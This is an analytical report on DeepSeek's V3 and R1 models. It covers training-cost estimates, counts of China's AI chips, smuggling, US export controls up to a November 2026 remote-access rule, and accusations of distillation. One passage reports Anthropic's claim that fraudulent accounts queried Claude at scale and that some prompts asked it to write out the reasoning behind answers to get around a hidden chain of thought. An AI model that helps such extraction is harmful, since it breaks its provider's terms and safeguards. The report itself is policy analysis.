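V3 took about one-eleventh of Llama's chip-hours and uses about one-eleventh as many parameters for each token. DeepSeek therefore got no more computation out of each chip than Meta did. It saved money because V3 needs less computation per token, and the difficult part was making such a model perform well. Sanderson and colleagues warn that differences in chips and methods complicate the comparison, but the gap in chip-hours can be explained without assuming that DeepSeek hid some of them.

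*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a different method but gives nearly the same estimate of the computing required. From general formulas for how much computing a model of a given size should need, it predicts 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. It prices those hours at only $2.9 million, or about $1.16 each, so the assumed rental price alone can change the total cost by nearly a factor of two.

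None of this proves that the run happened as DeepSeek described it. As Amodei noted, anyone can verify the size of the model but not the number of tokens it was trained on. But even if DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens as it reported, V3 would still have been cheap to train, because the run would have cost about $11 million, less than Anthropic spent on Sonnet.

### What R1 added

DeepSeek did not publish a cost for R1 until September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). According to the supplement, which also appears in the later version of *DeepSeek-R1*, the company used 512 H800s to train R1-Zero for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80. Creating examples for the supervised stages took another 5,000 chip-hours, bringing the total to 147,000, or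 $294,000 at the same rental rate of $2 per chip-hour. Adding the cost of V3's training run gives about $5.87 million.

This figure has the same kind of gaps as V3's. It excludes DeepSeek's earlier trials of the method on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, which used older A100 chips. But the amount is credible. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, the reinforcement learning stage of training for M1, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, used 512 H800s for three weeks and cost $530,000.

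Patel and colleagues wrote in January that R1 must have taken a considerable amount of computing, especially to generate training examples, and that DeepSeek had left the amount out of its paper because it would reveal that the company had more chips than it had implied. The published numbers suggest that R1 took less computing than they thought, since 512 chips is a quarter of the cluster that trained V3. The 5,000 hours reported for creating examples are plausible. DeepSeek kept about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, so each chip would have had to produce roughly 240 usable tokens per second. A server that handles many requests at once can do that, even if DeepSeek discarded several answers for each one it kept. Amodei's guess that producing R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap" was closer.

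Some of the press repeated January's mistake with a smaller number. The subtitle of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* says that the company made the model for $300,000, although the article explains that this was in addition to about $6 million for the base model. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared the $294,000 with Amodei's projection that a new model could cost more than $100 billion. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* followed the figure with Sam Altman's 2023 remark that OpenAI had spent "much more" than $100 million on training foundation models. Altman was talking about the counterpart of V3, whereas the $294,000 paid for a late stage of training on a model that already existed.

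### What DeepSeek spent altogether

A company that wanted to repeat DeepSeek's work from scratch would need far more than $6 million. Amodei estimated that 50,000 chips of the H800's generation cost about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 chips used for V3 would alone cost about $41 million. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had about 150 staff. If each was paid $100,000 a year, which is probably too low for people other companies were trying to hire, wages would add $15 million a year.

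| Figure | What it measures | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| $294,000 | The extra training that produced R1 | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| $5.576 million | V3's final training run | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| About $100 million | Training plus engineering and other accumulated costs | Unnamed third parties, cited by Goodrich |
| Over $500 million | Purchases of AI chips | Patel and colleagues |
| $944 million | Operating the computing clusters | Patel and colleagues |
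| About $1.6 billion | Buying servers | Patel and colleagues |

The three largest figures are the best-known answer to DeepSeek's claim, and they deserve as much suspicion as the claim. SemiAnalysis started from its belief that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips, a count it took from its own model of the chip market. It did not publish that model with the article, so readers cannot see how it arrived at the number or how far off it might be. It also does not state what period the $944 million covers. SemiAnalysis says DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses some of them for trading, so part of the cost is High-Flyer's.

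Amodei's $1 billion figure adds little support, because he took the number of chips from the same reporting. Mok gives a much lower price, $50 million for 50,000 H800s, but this must be a mistake. It comes to $1,000 per chip, while Mok values older A100s at about $8,000 each in the same passage.

The SemiAnalysis total covers servers that last for years and that DeepSeek used to develop several models and to answer millions of questions, so even if it is right about every chip, it cannot replace the $5.576 million as the "true" cost of V3. The smaller figure is useful to a rival that has a finished design and a cluster to rent, and needs to know what one run costs. An official who wants to know how many organisations could have produced V3 should look at the larger figures, though with a wide margin of error. By those figures DeepSeek was far from a small operation, which is why Patel and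 colleagues objected to people calling it a side project.

### Whether V3 was cheaper than the trend

Training costs usually fall each year, so V3's low cost is surprising only if it is lower than that trend would predict. Ho and colleagues estimated the decline from more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted an equation in which more parameters and more training text reduce a model's errors, and both become more effective each year. They found that the compute needed for a given result had halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of roughly five to 14 months.

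Epoch puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. V3 followed 21 months later, which allows for 2.6 halvings:

2.1 × 10²⁵ / 2^(21/8) ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

V3 used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimate is too imprecise for such a close match to be expected, since halving times of five and 14 months would give 1.1 × 10²⁴ and 7.4 × 10²⁴. V3 was also a better model than GPT-4, scoring about 133 on Epoch's index against about 126. DeepSeek therefore did somewhat better than the central trend, but it is hard to say by how much.

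Amodei used a similar comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to argue that V3's saving was no larger than usual. He combined his fourfold yearly fall in costs with a guess that V3's lag behind Sonnet was worth another factor of two, which would make an eightfold saving normal. His conclusion depends heavily on both assumptions. The table shows what V3 should have cost if Anthropic trained Sonnet a year earlier for $30 million, which is one reading of "a few $10M's".

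| Yearly fall in cost | If V3 was behind Sonnet by a factor of two | If V3 equalled Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68-fold (Amodei's team, 2020) | $8.9 million | $17.9 million |
| 2.8-fold (Ho and colleagues) | $5.3 million | $10.6 million |
| Fourfold (Amodei's guess) | $3.8 million | $7.5 million |

DeepSeek's $5.6 million is above trend only in the bottom-left case, which Amodei chose, and slightly so in the case just above it. Epoch's scores put V3 a little ahead of the original Sonnet, which favours the right-hand column. Amodei would reply that Sonnet remained much better at real programming, and DeepSeek's own tests partly support him: the October 2024 version of Sonnet repaired 50.8% of the faulty programs in SWE-bench Verified, and V3 repaired 42.0%. On the AIME mathematics competition, however, V3 scored 39.2% and Sonnet 16.0%. A fair estimate is that V3 cost between a third of the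 expected amount and the full amount, which is good engineering but much less than the revolution the headlines described.

The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B makes V3 look far more extraordinary, but it is probably misleading because Llama used a lot of compute for its ability. Meta released Llama only five months before V3. At the usual rate of progress, the compute needed should fall by about a third in that time, yet V3 used 91% fewer chip-hours and scored higher. Llama, however, took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than GPT-4, to do slightly better than GPT-4 had done 16 months earlier. On trend, about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have been enough. Anyone who assumed that a good open model needed as much compute as Llama was bound to find DeepSeek's figure incredible.

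American developers soon reported similar savings, as Amodei had predicted. OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss, released in August 2025, took 2.1 million chip-hours to train, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*. V3 and R1 together took 2.9 million.

Efficiency may not improve along a steady trend at all. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the replacement of an older design called the LSTM by the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. It attributes most of the rest to a better balance between model size and training text, and it found much smaller gains for small models. If this is right, progress comes in occasional jumps, and an eight-month halving time is only an average over a few big steps and long quiet periods. A forecaster could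 not then count on a sixfold saving in any particular 21 months, because it would depend on someone discovering how to achieve it.

Ho and colleagues published their estimate in March 2024, nine months before V3. An analyst could have combined it with the estimate for GPT-4 and calculated that by December, training a model as capable as GPT-4 would take about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About 2,000 H800s could do that in two months at an ordinary rate of use. Even with the slowest halving time in the range, about 4,000 would have been enough. The analyst could have concluded that the supply of advanced chips could no longer keep Chinese companies from building such a model, though not which company would build one. This is the strongest evidence in the cost figures for an assessment failure, at least among people who thought such a model required a vast cluster.

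The same analyst would still have missed R1, because no trend in pre-training costs could have predicted the gains from its extra training. Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training and deliberately left out later improvements. R1's extra training added about 5% to V3's chip-hours and raised the Epoch score from about 133 to nearly 140, more than the frontier had been gaining in a year before reasoning models.

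### Whether DeepSeek copied OpenAI

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely distill their own models. DeepSeek used an early member of the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning, and then used R1's answers to train the six smaller models it released alongside R1. In January 2025 the press reported that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models, which would break OpenAI's terms of service. Patel and colleagues also believed that some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models, while Amodei took no position.

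If the accusation were true, the cost figures would still be a correct count of chip-hours, but they would leave out part of the work that made R1 good, which would have taken place on OpenAI's chips and at OpenAI's expense.

DeepSeek answered in the Nature paper's supplement and in its published exchanges with the referees. It said it had trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and had not deliberately added OpenAI-generated text during the final phase of pre-training. It admitted that some of those web pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. It told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI.

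Two published details support that last denial. DeepSeek says the data for V3's base model ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Any OpenAI text in that data would therefore have come from older models, which did not reason at length. OpenAI also hid o1's chain of thought from users, as Amodei mentions in a footnote, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected o1's reasoning and trained on it. DeepSeek could have used o1's final answers, but R1-Zero needed only questions with known solutions, which are easy to find without OpenAI.

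Peer review did not settle the matter because the referees could not inspect the training data. Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure. He was persuaded mainly because other laboratories had got strong results with DeepSeek's recipe, which suggests that it works without examples taken from another company's models. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication", which is a fair assessment but a modest standard. DeepSeek's answers also gave less information about the writing and general question-answering examples that R1 inherited from V3's later training. On the present evidence, R1's reasoning is probably DeepSeek's own work, but its general knowledge and style may come partly from OpenAI's models.

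In February 2026 Anthropic made a more specific accusation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed only about 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek, and said that some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would be a way to get around a hidden chain of thought. Anthropic competes with all three companies and campaigns for tighter controls on China, but it also has the account records, which nobody else can see. Its report cannot show how DeepSeek built R1 a year earlier, but it makes it harder to assume that Chinese laboratories' abilities come only from their own chips and researchers.

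### Why copying defeats estimates based on inputs

Most outside estimates of an AI lab's capabilities start from its inputs. The analyst counts the lab's chips, guesses how efficiently it uses them, and works out how good a model it could train. Distillation makes the last step unreliable, because the student model also benefits from computing that the teacher model's owner paid for.

DeepSeek's small models show how large the error can be. The company trained existing open models on the 805,000 examples, going through the data two or three times. Guo and colleagues report that the resulting models reasoned better than the ordinary versions of the models they started from. For the version with 32 billion parameters, the formula used for V3 gives about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of V3's training compute. At V3's efficiency, that is no more than about 2,000 chip-hours, or $4,000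 at the assumed rent, so an analyst watching for large clusters would not have noticed the training.

A company that learns mainly from a rival's outputs can quickly come close to the rival's released models, but it has to do its own research to get ahead. Heavy distillation would therefore shorten the backward-looking gap without giving much reason to expect the follower to take the lead. It could also make the gap depend on the leader's decisions, since OpenAI or Anthropic might detect and close the accounts used to collect outputs, or keep its best model private.

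Forecasters can allow for this by treating an estimate based on chips and money as a lower bound on how capable a model a laboratory can release. In DeepSeek's case, they would have allowed for a model better than its own computing power could explain, whether or not DeepSeek had copied anyone. Testing the finished model avoids the problem but has to wait until the model is released.

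## Counting China's chips and predicting the effect of export controls

Nobody has a full count of China's AI chips, which makes capability estimates based on them uncertain. Buyers have had reasons to hide their purchases since October 2022, when American rules first barred them from the best processors. Published estimates for some sources of supply differ by a factor of ten or more. Errors that large matter much more for estimating how much AI China can run than for judging whether one laboratory could train a model like V3.

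### How an analyst adds up the chips

Chinese companies can import chips legally, go on using old ones, smuggle them, buy Chinese-made ones or rent them in data centres abroad. An analyst estimates the number of chips of each type, converts them to a common unit (usually Nvidia's H100) and adds them up:

total in H100s = sum over chip types of (number of chips × speed of that type / speed of an H100).

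The number of operations China could perform is the total multiplied by an H100's speed, the time available and the share of top speed that chips reach in practice (about 35% for V3).

| Source of chips | Main evidence | Main cause of error |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | Nvidia's accounts, customs records, licence applications | A licence permits a sale but does not prove that one took place |
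| Older stock | Past purchases, companies' technical papers | Some chips have failed or stand idle |
| Smuggled chips | Court cases, press investigations, online adverts | Analysts have to guess how many cases never came to light |
| Chinese production | Factory capacity, the share of chips that work, official testimony | "One chip" can mean one or two pieces of silicon |
| Rented capacity abroad | Data-centre contracts, lists of users in licence applications | Intermediaries can hide who the user is |

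Even the conversion to H100s depends on what the chips are used for. The campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety puts China's annual demand for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2023 rules, at 1.8 million. According to RAND, an H100 computes 6.7 times as fast, so those chips would equal about 270,000 H100s for training. But the H20 comes much closer to an H100 when a finished model answers questions, because it has fast memory, which matters more for that purpose than computing speed.

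Official limits can be a poor guide to how many chips China imports legally. In January 2026 the Commerce Department opened a route for selling China the H200, a chip that computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, exporters had to show that the computing power they sent to China would be no more than half of what they shipped to American customers. That cap would have allowed an enormous quantity, but using it as a forecast would have given the wrong number for reasons unrelated to American rules. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) notes from press reports that Beijing was blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones. In November 2026 Nvidia said it would stop selling to China altogether.

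Estimates of rented computing power and of smuggled chips can overlap. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, and that investigators also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. A chip that Megaspeed bought could be serving a Chinese customer from Malaysia or could be in China, so an analyst who adds the two estimates could count it twice.

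### Smuggled chips

The best-known estimate of chip smuggling into China comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) puts the number of AI chips smuggled in during 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

CNAS used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a plausible value for each unknown quantity, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to get a range. It modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small batches from resellers in third countries and forward them. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud-computing business abroad as a front, buy large volumes directly from server builders and divert some of them. The inputs include the number of such fronts and the size of their orders. Reported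 cases inform those inputs, but nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

The reported cases alone support only the bottom of the range. CNAS lists an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, another order worth $103 million, and a Singapore case involving $390 million of servers. At the first order's price of $50,000 per chip, all three come to about 12,000 chips, even if every server in the Singapore case reached China. Two other estimates are higher. A Chinese start-up founder guessed in 2024 that the country had more than 100,000 H100s, and CNAS found 132 adverts for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000. CNAS calls the advert data patchy and probably unreliable, and several resellers may have been advertising the same servers.

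Other people who repeat the estimate tend to leave out the range. The Center for AI Safety's campaign page gives the figure as "an estimated 140,000 advanced AI chips" reaching China in 2024 but doesn't mention that the true number might be 10,000, so readers will think the chips were counted.

CNAS also estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. That capacity includes Huawei's chips and legally imported H20s but excludes older stock and rented capacity. If the true share was 10%, an analyst who ignored smuggling would have underestimated the year's new capacity by a tenth. If it was 40%, the true figure was 1.67 times the analyst's. Ho and colleagues found that the computing needed for a given result halves about every eight months. At that rate, better methods would offset a 1.67-fold error in about six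 months and the median error in just over one month.

CNAS (2023) foresaw the growth in smuggling. Its forecast for 2025, published in October 2023, had an upper bound implying that smugglers might bring about 4% of the world's AI chips to China. It described the range as wide and said its estimates mainly showed that large-scale smuggling was "at least plausible". Epoch AI judges that events bore out the prediction, because three American news organisations found widespread smuggling in 2024. The forecast was a sound early warning because it gave a date and a range and acknowledged how much was unknown. It left less excuse for assuming in 2024 that the rules worked as written.

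CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* argues that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, because smugglers combine several tactics and investigators tend to look at each separately. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the rules, is also small, with a 2025 budget of $191 million. CNAS calculated that the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double what BIS spent on enforcement in a year. Better enforcement would also improve the count of China's chips. CNAS proposed that BIS require notice whenever a controlled chip changes hands abroad, and that chips carry software to prove they are not in China.

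### Huawei's output

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Estimates of its 2025 production seem to conflict. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. The Financial Times had reported in February that the company planned to make 400,000, with 100,000 of the newer 910C and 300,000 of the older 910B. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reported that officials believed Huawei already had enough silicon for a million 910Cs.

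Much of the disagreement between these figures comes from their units. A 910C contains two pieces of silicon, called dies, and a 910B contains one. The reported plan therefore needed 500,000 dies, while Kessler's 200,000 chips needed 400,000 if they were all 910Cs. The CSIS figure was an existing stock rather than a yearly rate. It covered about two million dies that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for companies secretly acting for Huawei. An estimate based only on Chinese factories would have missed these dies, but counting them all as finished chips would have overstated Huawei's supply, because Huawei also needed scarce high-speed memory and some chips fail during assembly.

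The sources' interests also matter. BIS had a reason to give a low figure, since that makes its rules look effective. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for tighter controls, repeats the 200,000 figure as what Huawei "can produce" each year, though Kessler was speaking only of 2025. Still, by all the estimates, Chinese chips were a minor factor for the models that surprised people. CNAS found that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two had used Chinese chips for training. By Parekh's account, Nvidia's chips still supplied more than 25 times as much AI computing power as Huawei's in 2026.

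### What DeepSeek had

DeepSeek acquired its hardware in stages. In a ChinaTalk interview soon after R1's release, the investor Kevin Xu said that the company's own data centre probably dated from 2019, before ChatGPT or the export controls, because hedge funds like to own the machines they trade with. According to Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, when it was legal to do so.

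That purchase deserves more attention than it usually gets. An A100 performs up to 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so 10,000 of them could outpace the 2,048 H800s that trained V3. At the same 35% of top speed, they would have finished V3's main training run in

3.3 × 10²⁴ / (10,000 × 312 × 10¹² × 0.35) ≈ 3.0 million seconds, or about 35 days.

Training would actually have taken longer, perhaps twice as long, because the A100 has less memory than the H800 and cannot use the 8-bit arithmetic with which V3's engineers sped up training. DeepSeek would also have had no computing power left for experiments. But once somebody had invented V3's methods, even a perfectly enforced chip ban from October 2022 could not have stopped DeepSeek from using them.

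DeepSeek says it trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which could be legally exported to China until October 2023. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, accept that account and treat both models as examples of innovation on hardware that complied with export controls.

The disputed figure of 50,000 chips appears in two estimates that counted different chips. A few days before the market fell, Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said on television that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which it could not discuss because export controls forbade them. Patel and colleagues' 50,000 covered the whole Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and the H20, and they estimated about 10,000 each of the first two. If the rest were H20s, and 6.7 H20s matched one H100 for training,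 the fleet would equal 20,000 + 30,000 / 6.7, or roughly 24,500 H100s, about half of Wang's figure. Only the 10,000 H100s would have been unlawful to ship to China.

In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around export controls. Nvidia replied that its review showed DeepSeek using lawfully acquired H800s, and DeepSeek did not answer Reuters's questions. In February 2026 an American official said that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwells, the generation after Hopper, probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek again did not respond. A few months earlier, Nvidia had called a press report of Blackwells smuggled to DeepSeek far-fetched, but promised to follow up any tip.

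The officials were anonymous and published no evidence. Nvidia wanted to keep selling to China and had little reason to look for smuggled chips. The dispute hardly matters for V3 and R1, because the hours and chips that DeepSeek reported are enough to produce those models, and the H800s were legal when Nvidia sold them. This supports Heim and Huang's complaint that the rules came late more than Ferguson's complaint that nobody enforced them. The Blackwell allegation, if true, would support Ferguson, but it concerns a model released more than a year after R1.

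A national chip count would not have settled the question. The cluster used to train V3 was about 1.5% of the size of CNAS's median estimate for the number of chips smuggled into China in a single year, so an analyst could have known China's total to within a few per cent without knowing whether one hedge fund owned 2,000 advanced chips.

### What R1 refutes

People who said that export controls would "hold China back" might have meant that the controls would prevent Chinese companies from building models near the frontier, delay such models, or limit how many models China could train and how many people could use them. R1 bears on each of these predictions differently.

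R1 showed that the prediction that the 2023 and 2024 export controls would prevent Chinese models from getting near the frontier was wrong. By the fairest measure, R1 was less than three months behind. Schmidt had relied on a version of this prediction. The A100 calculation makes it doubtful that stricter rules would have held DeepSeek back enough, although they would have made things much harder for a company without an old stockpile of chips.

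No single model can refute the claim that export controls delay Chinese AI developers, because that would require knowing when R1 would have appeared without the controls. The potential effect of stricter rules is easier to estimate. If DeepSeek had been able to buy only H20s, as RAND imagined, V3's main training run would have taken 17.8 million chip-hours, 6.7 times as many as it did. On 2,048 chips, that is about a year instead of less than two months. DeepSeek could have kept to the original schedule with about 13,700 H20s, which a well-funded company could have bought legally until April 2025. The stricter rule would therefore have made V3 more expensive or delayed it, probably by months. The actual rules had a smaller effect because they allowed the H800.

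**Number and use.** R1 does little to weaken this prediction, and Liang Wenfeng gave the best evidence for it. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said, "Money has never been the problem for us," and blamed "bans on shipments of advanced chips". He was speaking to a Chinese audience half a year before R1 made him famous, so he was unlikely to be trying to influence the American debate. He may have exaggerated about money, since Xu recalled that Liang had earlier tried and failed to raise venture capital. But Xu agreed about the chips. He said that DeepSeek would have few ways to spend even $100 billion, partly because of the controls, and that Chinese companies would immediately try to buy chips if Washington relaxed the controls.

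There is evidence against a general chip shortage, though. Xu's interviewer, Jordan Schneider, described a "weird chip surplus" in China, with processors scattered among local governments and large technology companies, and thought that a partnership could multiply DeepSeek's computing power. CNAS cites a Financial Times article from September 2024 headlined "Nvidia's AI Chips are Cheaper to Rent in China Than US". A general shortage should have made them more expensive. The most likely explanation is that China had many small clusters of older chips, which are cheap to rent but of little use for a large training run. Liang's complaint was about advanced chips, so both accounts can be right if China was short of those but not of chips in general.

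Jin and colleagues offer some of the first broad evidence on Brookings' claim that the controls backfired by making Chinese engineers more efficient. After the 2022 rules, Chinese researchers shifted, relative to American researchers, towards subjects such as compressing models and running them cheaply. Chinese developers also made more copies ("forks") of open language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub around major American policy announcements. The increase was 0.143 forks per project per week for projects associated with China and 0.012 for American ones.

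The comparison with American developers rules out explanations that would have affected both countries equally, but not the appearance of a popular Chinese model around the same time. The effect is also small, about one extra copy of each project every seven weeks. Jin and colleagues claim only an association, and we can't tell from a shift in research subjects whether Chinese laboratories made more progress overall than they would have with plenty of chips, though Liang evidently thought he would have done better with them.

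### Why January 2025 was early for a verdict

Export controls restrict the supply of new chips, but a laboratory trains its models on the chips it already has. A ban can therefore take years to affect a laboratory's stock, and the American bans were incomplete and changed over time.

The table shows the main changes. Its source for the earliest is Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), and its source for the May 2026 guidance is Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

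| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | Washington notifies Nvidia and its rival AMD of limits on their best chips |
| 7 October 2022 | First general rule; Nvidia responds with the H800 |
| October–November 2023 | Tighter rule covers the H800; Nvidia responds with the H20 |
| April 2025 | H20 exports need a licence |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce a worldwide licensing system announced in January |
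| January 2026 | BIS agrees to consider licences for the H200 |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS confirms that the 2023 rule covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries |
| 19 November 2026 | Rule on remote access takes effect |

DeepSeek bought its chips before the tighter rule, and V3 appeared about 13 months after it, when those chips were still nearly as good as any on the market. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubles every 1.43 years. At that rate, the best new chips are about 1.6 times as fast as a company's old ones after one year, and about seven times as fast after four. If controls work, their effect should therefore grow over time, and January 2025 was near the start of that process.

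Late enforcement made the wait longer. The guidance of May 2026 explained a requirement dating from November 2023. Quartz (2026) reported that the question was whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Blackwells without licences. A BIS spokesperson said the guidance only clarified what had always been required. If companies had misunderstood the requirement for two and a half years, deliberately or not, the written rule was a poor guide to the chips they could get.

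The US government also loosened the controls before their effect was clear. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the recent rule change would cut the speed advantage of the fastest controlled chip over the fastest exportable one from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. That is a 6.7-fold reduction, equal to the H100's advantage over the H20, so the change in effect lets China move from the H20 to a chip as fast as the H100. To predict in 2024 what the controls would do by 2026, a forecaster would also have had to predict who would win the presidential election and what Nvidia would persuade the winner to allow.

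For these reasons, it was reasonable in January 2025 to defend the controls by saying it was too early to judge them. That defence becomes an evasion if nobody says when they can be judged. Amodei named a period, 2026 or 2027. Most defenders named none, and because each set of rules has had a loophole, they could always say that the real controls had not yet begun.

### The rule of November 2026

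Rental was the largest remaining loophole. American rules restricted shipping advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could lawfully rent the same chips in Malaysia and use them over the internet. Tang reports that Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, told Congress in 2025 that this gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. Parekh, summarising a report by The Information in his newsletter, writes that Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips this way and that the rented chips were vital to training Kimi K3.

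BIS (2026) presented its new rule as aligning the treatment of remote access with existing controls on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Data centres that were already providing it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer is American-owned.

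The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 or H800 scores about 990 × 16 = 15,840, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of these chips. V3's cluster of 2,048 would be well over it. The 512 chips that DeepSeek used for R1's extra training would fall below it, as long as the data centre rented little else to Chinese companies. The rule counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to split a large job between sites. It would therefore obstruct the training of a large new base model much more than the smaller, later stage that turned V3 into R1.

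The count of rented chips may also improve. Tang reports that data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users. The January 2026 rule on exports to China, published in the Federal Register, already required applicants to list remote users in China or with Chinese parent companies. Before that rule, outsiders mostly had to infer such use from contracts and leaks.

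Forecasts of the rule's effect appeared within days. The best-known is that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could grow to nine months, from between three and six. That estimate came from internal discussions at DeepSeek in October, a month before BIS issued the rule, and it assumes that American companies completely stop distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic had started policing attempts to train on their models' answers much more aggressively in September. Commentators have attached the estimate to the rule, but nobody at DeepSeek appears to have estimated the rule's own effect.

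The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. This would increase its average lag behind the American frontier even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before, because a laboratory falls further behind every month until its next release. If American progress is steady, the average lag is the lag on release day plus half the time between releases. Going from six months to 12 would therefore add three months to the average lag and six months to the lag just before each release.

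Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because of safeguards against distillation. A source told The Business Times that the chip rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs like models with two or three trillion. If independent tests confirm this, a shortage will have coincided with a gain in efficiency, as it did with V3.

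These forecasts are better than most of what people said before R1, because they include numbers and two of them state their conditions. But they come second-hand from anonymous people whose companies could benefit from sounding hurt, whether they want Washington to relax the controls or Beijing to help. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reflects its sources' pessimism as much as their estimates, and one researcher interviewed for it was considering giving up AI training altogether.

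Even if the forecast proves accurate, it will be hard to tell whether the rule was responsible. Within about three months, American laboratories tightened their defences against distillation, BIS restricted rentals and Nvidia stopped selling to China, while Beijing continued to discourage purchases of Nvidia chips. If the gap reaches nine months in 2027, supporters of the controls will probably credit them, though any of the other changes could have produced it. Timing offers one way to separate the causes. Delays before mid-February 2027, when existing data centres must have their licences, would suggest that the defences against distillation were mainly responsible. The loss of rented chips should show up later, in the large models that Chinese companies would have started training that spring.

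## What research papers and staff records showed in advance

Analysts could read DeepSeek's papers even if they could not tell how many chips it had. The company published the papers in English, and Institutional Investor counted more than ten before R1. The table lists the main things an outsider could have known by 19 January 2025, the day before R1's release.

| Date | What appeared | What DeepSeek reported |
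|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | First interview with Liang Wenfeng | High-Flyer had set up a separate company to build large models |
| January 2024 | DeepSeek LLM | A 67-billion-parameter model ahead of Meta's Llama 2 70B |
| February 2024 | DeepSeekMath | A small model close to GPT-4 in competition mathematics |
| May 2024 | V2 | A large model that was far cheaper to train and run |
| June 2024 | Coder V2 | An open model ahead of GPT-4 Turbo on programming tests |
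| July 2024 | Second interview with Liang | The company was short of chips and was betting on mathematics and code |
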